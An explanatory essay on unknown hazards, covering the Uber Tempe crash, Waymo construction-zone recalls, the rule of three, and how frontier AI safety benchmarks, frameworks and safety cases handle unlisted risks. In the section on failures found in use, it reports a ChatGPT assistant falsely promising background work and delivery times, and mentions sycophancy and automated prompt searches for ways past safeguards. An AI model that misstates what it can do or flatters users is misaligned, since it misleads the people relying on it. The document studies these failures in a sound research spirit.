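Just before 10 p.m., a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

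The software located objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its earlier positions and its likely goal. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

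It never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
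| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and stopping in time would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in such emergencies, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. The car did not warn the operator during that second. It then sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard when braking could only soften a collision.

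The operator had been streaming a video on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

### What the software left out

The software had a "pedestrian" class, but it did not include crossing in the middle of the block among a pedestrian's possible goals. Uber's staff knew that people do this. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. In Dietterich's terms, jaywalking was outside the modelled universe but inside the known one, like the fifty-fifth group of insects.

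The NTSB's timeline gives the software's classifications without confidence scores, so it is less clear whether the software also made confident errors. The frequent changes in classification were a sign of uncertainty, but the software was not designed to use them. Each time the classification changed, it disregarded the woman's earlier positions, even though they would have shown her moving across the road however it classified her.

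The software also had a catch-all class, "other", and put her in it several times. Detecting an unfamiliar object didn't help, because the design assumed that unfamiliar objects stay still. A rule to slow down for any unidentified object near the car's path would have been safer, though it would also have caused more unnecessary braking.

After the crash, Uber added crossing mid-block as a possible goal, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. Uber could have made these changes earlier with what it already knew. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But the simulation tested the software on the crash that had prompted the changes, so it provides little evidence about other omissions.

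The missing goal was only part of the cause. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing one. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Leaving Volvo's system on would have given the car a second method that could work when the first failed, as in Dietterich's portfolios.

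### Waymo's construction zones

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone near Phoenix, and the same thing happened five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo restricted its freeway driving that month. In June, Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 cars. From 16 June, it updated the software to detect construction zones and avoid entering them, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

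The Associated Press (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that three Waymo cars entered another active closure, on Route 101, on 5 November. Separately, on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo said nobody was hurt on Route 101 and its cars hit nothing. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

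Every driver has seen a construction zone, so "unknown unknown" describes one poorly. The recall report gave two possible causes. One was that the software failed to recognise the zone, which would be a confident error if it assigned a high probability to the lane being open. The other was that it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In that case, it could have represented the cones correctly and still driven between them to avoid a danger it ranked as worse. This second failure fits neither meaning of "unknown unknown", because it can happen without a gap in the model or a wrong label.

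An earlier recall raises a similar question. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The agency's letter acknowledging the recall describes software that might slow the car and then drive it into standing water. If the car slowed because of the water, the software had detected the hazard but responded badly.

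By November, Waymo had named the construction hazard in a recall and released a fix, but it apparently didn't know that the fix would fail on Route 101. Closures differ in their signs, cones, vehicles and lighting, so engineers can know the category well and still miss an arrangement that their software can't handle. The patrol officers' manoeuvre is a better candidate for an unmodelled unknown, because software can represent a police car without representing what its driver is trying to make the traffic do. Only Waymo can say whether its software represented the officers' intention.

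### A good average

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The rate was 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77, or about 841 fewer crashes in total. Waymo also calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The company publishes its crash data so that others can check the comparison. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

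These figures are good evidence that the cars are safer on average. They are also compatible with the freeway incidents, because a car that drives through a closure without hitting anything doesn't add to the crash count. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the comparison can't show whether its cars are safer there.

A rare situation that the cars always handle badly would hardly change their average crash rate. If one such situation arose every 10 million miles and always injured somebody, it would add 0.1 crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.77. Waymo would still have 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although that situation would have caused about 27 crashes over the distance driven so far.

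The average also hides large differences between types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below it. A regulator can therefore accept the overall figure and still restrict the cars on one kind of road.

### The rule of three

For the rarest accidents, the record may contain no events at all. Suppose a car has a constant probability p of a certain accident in each mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The probability of n miles without the accident is

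(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This equals 0.05 when pn = −ln 0.05, which is about 3. If p were greater than 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate after n miles with no event is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The Good–Turing estimate, by contrast, is zero for any record with no singletons, however short.

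Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three cities, but how much this tells us about safety depends on how far its cars drove there. The last two columns give crashes per million miles.

| City | Miles driven | Upper bound for Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.142 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.348 | 0.22 |

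Waymo's page lists a 100 per cent reduction in such crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that the cars have fewer of them than people do, and the record in Austin is just enough to show it. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes on average over the same distance, and they would have had none about 15 per cent of the time by luck alone.

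Deaths are rarer still. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB put road deaths in 2018 at 36,560. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023, according to a campaign group's figure in a news report on Waymo's safety record. The years differ, but together the numbers give a rate of roughly 1.14 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher, a company would need

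3 ÷ (1.14 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 263 million miles

without a death. One death would raise the requirement to about 415 million miles, and two would raise it to about 551 million. Showing that the cars cause half as many deaths as human drivers would take about 525 million miles with none. Waymo's total is only slightly above the lowest of these figures, and its summary counts deaths together with serious injuries. The national rate also covers freeways, country roads and old cars, so it is a rough standard for a taxi service in cities.

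#### When the road or the software changes

The calculation assumes that p stays the same over all n miles. Suppose a company drives 271 million miles without a death but replaces its software after the first 200 million. The current software has then driven only 71 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 4.2 deaths per 100 million, almost four times the human rate. The company can count the earlier miles only by assuming that the update made nothing worse. If it updates the software every few weeks, no version will drive far enough for this method to show that it is as safe as a human driver.

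New roads cause the same difficulty. A hundred million miles of driving on city streets provide little evidence about how the cars will drive on a freeway at night with half its lanes closed, because they rarely or never met anything like it.

Uber's record in Tempe had both weaknesses. Before the fatal crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, none of which involved hitting a pedestrian. Even if all 50,000 trips on the route had been independent tests of the same system, by the rule of three the rate of pedestrian collisions could still have been as high as one in 17,000 trips. But the trips tested the software together with its human operators. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, so most of the earlier trips no longer represented the system it was running.

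### Sorting scenarios with ISO 21448

The rule of three doesn't tell engineers which situations to work on. For that, the car industry has the international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers harm from systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough, whereas the older ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether they are hazardous:

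| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Confirm that the system handles them | Improve the design or restrict its use, then test again |
| **Unknown** | No action needed, though testing may reveal some | Search for them, and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low |

To find unknown hazards, engineers can randomly vary conditions in a simulator or drive long distances on real roads. Each discovery moves a scenario into the top row, where they can deal with it directly. They can't test hazards they haven't found, so they have to argue statistically that few remain, and that argument is subject to the limits of the rule of three.

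"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, which differs from both meanings in AI research. Jaywalking was a known hazardous scenario for Uber, although its software had no jaywalking goal for pedestrians. Uber's own operators had already found this hazard, so the company didn't need a better search for unknown ones. By November, freeway closures were also a known hazardous scenario for Waymo. Most of the failures in these records therefore seem to involve known hazards that the companies handled badly.

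That conclusion depends partly on how broadly one describes a scenario. Everybody had listed "construction zone", but probably not "three cars meet this particular arrangement of cones on Route 101". After an accident, investigators can nearly always make the hazard look familiar by describing it in general terms. The case against Uber is stronger because its staff had met the specific hazard many times and had trained for it.

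### Near misses

Accidents are too rare to reveal most hazards, so safety engineers also study near misses. As Dietterich describes the usual method, designers list the known hazards and put a safety margin around each, and the car records a near miss whenever it enters a margin. This method misses the case, described earlier, of the pedestrian who jumps clear.

A better definition asks what would have happened if something had gone slightly differently. Dietterich, in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, states it in terms of a utility U(s), which measures how good a state s is. Take the state s that the car actually reached, go back a few steps, and make a small change to the earlier state or to the car's action. If a causal model predicts that this would have led to a state s′ with

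U(s′) ≪ U(s),

meaning a very much worse result, the event was a near miss. For the pedestrian, the change is that she reacts a second later. The model then predicts a collision, so the car should report a near miss even though its recorded distance was acceptable.

The definition needs a limit on the size of the change. Almost any car that passes a person on the pavement would have hit them if they had stepped out at the wrong moment, and a system that reported every such case would make the serious ones hard to find. A sensible limit would depend on how likely each change is, which designers would have to estimate.

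A near-miss detector also needs a causal model that includes the relevant behaviour. Uber's software did not include crossing mid-block as a possible goal for a pedestrian, so a detector built on the same model might have left out the possibility of someone stepping out there. It would be most useful for known hazards that the car avoided by luck or by somebody else's quick reaction. For unmodelled hazards, a person may have to notice the event. On Highway 280, another motorist filmed the Waymo car trying to pass the patrol officers.

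### High-reliability organisations

Dietterich recommends high-reliability organisations as a model. The term comes from research by Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. Staff in these organisations examine near misses, practise improvising, and keep track of what is happening from moment to moment. They assume that the system can fail in ways nobody has yet observed. In a crisis, the person best able to solve the problem takes charge, whatever their rank.

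Uber's test programme lacked several of these habits. The company taught operators to watch for jaywalkers but didn't change the software to account for them. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the company had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. It also removed the second operator and Volvo's braking system, both of which could have contained an error. Dietterich, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warns that systems tend to drift towards the limits of safe operation, and lists staff reductions among the disturbances that designers must guard against.

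After the crash, Uber set up a safety department, put two people in each car again, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Any employee could now ask the company to suspend testing over a safety concern. Uber expected to need four to five years to put its full safety management system in place.

Good habits may not be enough. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in extremely complex systems. The NTSB also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as failures become rarer. Better software can therefore make a human supervisor less reliable. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times without trouble, and so had little reason to expect any on the next trip.

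AI could take over some of this work, but Dietterich judged it far from ready. He gave autonomous systems an A for tracking their situation, a B for detecting anomalies and near misses, a D for explaining them, and an F for improvising a response. Those grades probably date from around 2018 and may be too harsh now, but explaining an incident still matters as much as detecting it. Waymo had recorded more than a dozen construction-zone incidents when it updated its software in June, and five months later its cars drove into another closure.

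## How safety assessments of advanced AI treat risks nobody has listed

Carmakers can draw on a century of road accidents when they list hazards. Developers of *frontier* models, the most advanced general-purpose AI, have only a few years' experience, and a new model may do things that no earlier one could. Researchers usually test such models with *benchmarks*, standard sets of prompts or tasks with a fixed scoring method. A benchmark can reveal only the failures its scoring covers, so its designers need some idea of what may go wrong.

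### Two benchmarks out of 210

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by whether researchers are aware of the risk and whether they understand it, meaning they have evidence of how the failure happens.

| | Researchers understand the risk | Researchers don't understand it |
|---|---|---|
| **Aware of it** | Known knowns: 170 | Known unknowns: 33 |
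| **Not aware of it** | Unknown knowns: 5 | Unknown unknowns: 2 |

A benchmark that measures offensive language with established prompts tests for known knowns. A program that keeps altering prompts to find new ways past a model's safeguards tests for known unknowns, because its designers expect that kind of failure but not its exact form. Unknown knowns are problems that other specialists have documented but safety testers overlook, such as the loss of accuracy when inputs differ from the training data. Unknown unknowns are behaviours that nobody foresaw. As in ISO 21448, "unknown" here means unknown to people.

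One of the two benchmarks in the last group used test questions written by language models and revealed tendencies such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The other had several models interact.

Two of the researchers sorted ten benchmarks to agree on the categories. The team then divided up the collection, and a second person checked each decision. The boundaries between categories are still loose, since a problem can be familiar to one group of researchers and new to another. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. They found their sample by searching papers for terms that included "benchmark", so they would have missed exploratory tests under other names. The survey is therefore good evidence that benchmarks are rarely open-ended, but not that researchers rarely run exploratory tests.

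Benchmark questions can't target a wholly unforeseen behaviour, because somebody has to think of a behaviour before writing a question about it. Yu and colleagues accept that nobody can list the unknowns, but argue that open-ended methods can still find some. An assessment can fix the procedure instead of the questions. For example, a laboratory could give ten testers 40 hours each with every new model and judge afterwards what they found. The results would be harder to compare than benchmark scores, because a model with more reported failures may be worse or may have had better testers.

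Three of the survey's ten recommendations concern which risks benchmarks cover. The first is to state which risks a benchmark leaves out, which only 72 of the 210 benchmarks do. The second is to search more widely, for example by altering prompts automatically, testing groups of models together, and crediting outsiders who submit new failures, much as Beat the Machine paid people to find a classifier's errors. The third is to include problems that machine-learning researchers already understand. This probably takes the least effort, because it requires reading existing work rather than discovering new problems.

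Yu and colleagues also propose converting a benchmark score into an estimate of how often users will meet a failure:

(1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category.

Claude 3 Haiku, an early 2024 model, refused 80.6 per cent of test prompts for sexual content. Such queries made up 5.93 per cent of a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the estimated exposure is (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 = 0.0115, or about one query in 87. For violence and extremism, the model refused 84.8 per cent of prompts and the share of queries was 0.79 per cent, which gives about one query in 830. (These refusal rates follow the paper's appendix, because its main text attaches them to the wrong categories.) Although the refusal rates are similar, the estimated exposure differs almost tenfold.

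The formula needs two numbers for each category. An unlisted category has neither, so it adds nothing to the estimated total.

### What companies promise to look for

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published *safety frameworks*, documents that describe how they will identify and control severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

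Two criteria cover a company's commitment to search for unknown risks before it releases a frontier model, one for searches by its own staff and the other for searches by third parties. For a high score, the company's framework must also specify the searchers' time, resources and access to the model, and explain why they have the right expertise. Searchers may look for a new area of risk or a new route to harm in a familiar area. For example, a model that can take in longer texts may learn more from a single prompt, which could change how people misuse it.

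The internal search counts for 70 per cent of the combined score and the external search for 30 per cent.

| Company | Internal search | Third-party search | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| G42 and NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On this scale, 10 per cent means that the framework barely acknowledges the idea. Amazon and G42 mention that testing may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions that it may test for "emerging risks". (Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, as they disclose.)

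The combined score makes up 20 per cent of the mark for identifying risks, which is a quarter of the total, so a perfect commitment to open-ended search would add only 5 percentage points to a company's overall score. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent, so companies lost most of their points on other criteria.

Scores for spotting new risks after release were a little better. Meta scored 63 per cent, Cohere and G42 each scored 25 per cent, and no other company scored more than 10 per cent.

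Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks promise, so a company that scored zero may still search for unlisted risks. In a 2022 research paper, Anthropic described open-ended *red teaming*, in which people try to make a model misbehave, but it received no credit because its framework contains no such commitment. A company could also score well for promising to search and then do it badly.

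The frameworks have changed, though not clearly towards open-ended search. OpenAI's first version set up a dedicated workstream to add new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The version that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections in 2025 on harmful manipulation, misalignment, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. These additions lengthen the list of named risks but don't commit anyone to look for unnamed ones. The third version of Anthropic's framework, issued in February 2026, too late for the assessment, dropped the company's promise to pause development unilaterally.

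Companies may have a legal reason to avoid such promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, and it is still unclear what counts as a violation. No company can safely promise to find every unknown risk, but it could commit to a certain number of testers and hours and to certain levels of access. An auditor could check these commitments, and they are close to what the two criteria require.

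### Doubts about the safety argument

Some developers also write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An argument can be valid at every step and still leave something out. AI tools have made such omissions harder to notice because they can produce a convincing document that nobody involved fully understands.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that the person who approves a system should have to show that they understand it. That person writes a statement about the system, the safety argument, the decision, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of another. Those reasons matter because someone may understand everything else and still be answering the wrong question.

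The method looks for *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might fail. Reviewers find some of these by checking for "pathological coherence", where an argument fits together only because somebody left out awkward facts. They ask, for example, whether the authors drew the system's boundary too narrowly to make the case work, or played down an expert's objection. Robin Bloomfield's earlier paper, *Understanding* (2026), suggested defeaters designed to resist such forced coherence.

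The decision-maker keeps a list of things they don't understand and records whether the decision depends on each one. Not knowing how a test works internally is harmless if they need only its result. If the decision depends on an assumption they don't understand, they must come to understand it, justify relying on somebody who does, or decline to decide.

The register can contain only gaps that the decision-maker can name. For anything else, the method relies on the decision-maker's unease. A decision-maker who feels that something is wrong has to investigate, and if the feeling persists, it becomes a defeater. This is a sensible use of a vague warning, but as Fauriat's turkey example shows, a lack of unease is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

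Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks with a team of four, using an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted an AI agent to write code for its products. The team listed 18 defeaters. One challenged the claim that the company had identified all the remaining risks, on the grounds that long use of the agent might change employees' behaviour in ways nobody could foresee. The team rated this defeater highly severe and judged that no further evidence or argument could resolve it.

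Comparison with another field was more productive. When the team read a report on the risks posed by human insiders, they found that their case had not considered whether the agent might influence employees, or help a malicious one gain skills or access. This fits Fauriat's view that somebody with a different perspective usually has to point out what is missing. During the trial, the team also changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in further controls and evidence.

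The trial shows that the method can raise useful doubts, but it doesn't show how many important ones the method misses. The people who built the case also reviewed it. They reported no pathological coherence, although they acknowledged that the case still included an older argument they considered flawed. They also wrote tests of a decision-maker's understanding but didn't try them on anyone.

### Failures found in use

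*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), published by OpenAI, describes an open-ended search of real ChatGPT conversations. AI models read past conversations from users whose settings allowed it, without a list of failures to look for. The models looked for conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, then tried to work out whether the assistant had caused this. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

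In one conversation, the assistant ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of help instead of taking the obvious next step. In another, it promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times, and the user waited for hours. A benchmark that scores single replies would miss the first failure because each reply looks harmless by itself. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of their 210 benchmarks use only single exchanges.

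Sheahan checked the method in two ways. The judges reproduced differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users had already noticed, and more capable judges did better on conversations labelled by experts. Both checks rely on failures that people could already recognise, so they don't measure how many unfamiliar ones the judges miss. The search also starts with unhappy users, so it will probably overlook failures that users enjoy, such as flattery.

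The examples also don't show that OpenAI had no test for these behaviours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which limited internal use of a new model revealed unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had not captured. The company found the behaviour by monitoring everyday work rather than through a planned open-ended test, then paused access and built new evaluations from the failures.

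Finding a new failure is useful only if the developer responds well. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the cycle of finding and responding to failures can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but that patching one symptom after another leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". A new evaluation can confirm that a particular failure is gone even though its cause remains.

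### When to stop looking

A fixed benchmark ends after its last question, but an open-ended search has no set end. Like the paid searches for classifier errors, it also doesn't show how much it has missed. A company could therefore call a model safe after a week of searching that found little. Even if it searched for a year, critics could still say it stopped too soon.

Yu and colleagues faced a small version of this problem in their survey of benchmarks, which they read in batches until new batches stopped revealing new patterns. This happened after 160 benchmarks, and they read 50 more to make sure. Testers could decide when to stop in the same way, but this gives a weak guarantee. By the rule of three, if 50 randomly sampled cases reveal no new pattern, up to 6 per cent of further cases could still reveal one. The guarantee is weaker still if testers keep trying similar ideas, because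 their cases aren't a random sample.

A short list of findings may also reflect a lack of knowledge. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that the areas where it lists few problems are not necessarily in better shape, and that researchers may not yet understand them well enough to say what is wrong.

Two teams that test a system separately can roughly estimate how many kinds of failure both have missed by comparing their results. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose a company's own testers find 40 kinds of failure, outside testers find 30, and 12 kinds are on both lists. The outside testers found 12 of the company's 40, or 30 per cent. If they found the same share of all the kinds of failure, there are about 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 in total. The two teams have found 58 between them, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

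This estimate is probably too low. Both teams will tend to find the obvious failures, so their lists will overlap more than if the searches were independent. The estimate also leaves out any failure that neither team would recognise. Still, it gives a company a reason to commission both of the searches that Stelling and colleagues look for, and to keep the teams apart until they have finished.

Neither fixed benchmarks nor open-ended searches measure how much of a model's possible dangerous behaviour they cover, so the lack of such a measure is not a good reason to prefer benchmarks. A model can pass every question on a list that omits the most dangerous behaviour. The limitation matters more when an open-ended search is used to certify that a model is safe. A developer has good reason to delay release if testers are still finding a new serious failure every few hours, but a month without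 new findings is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.
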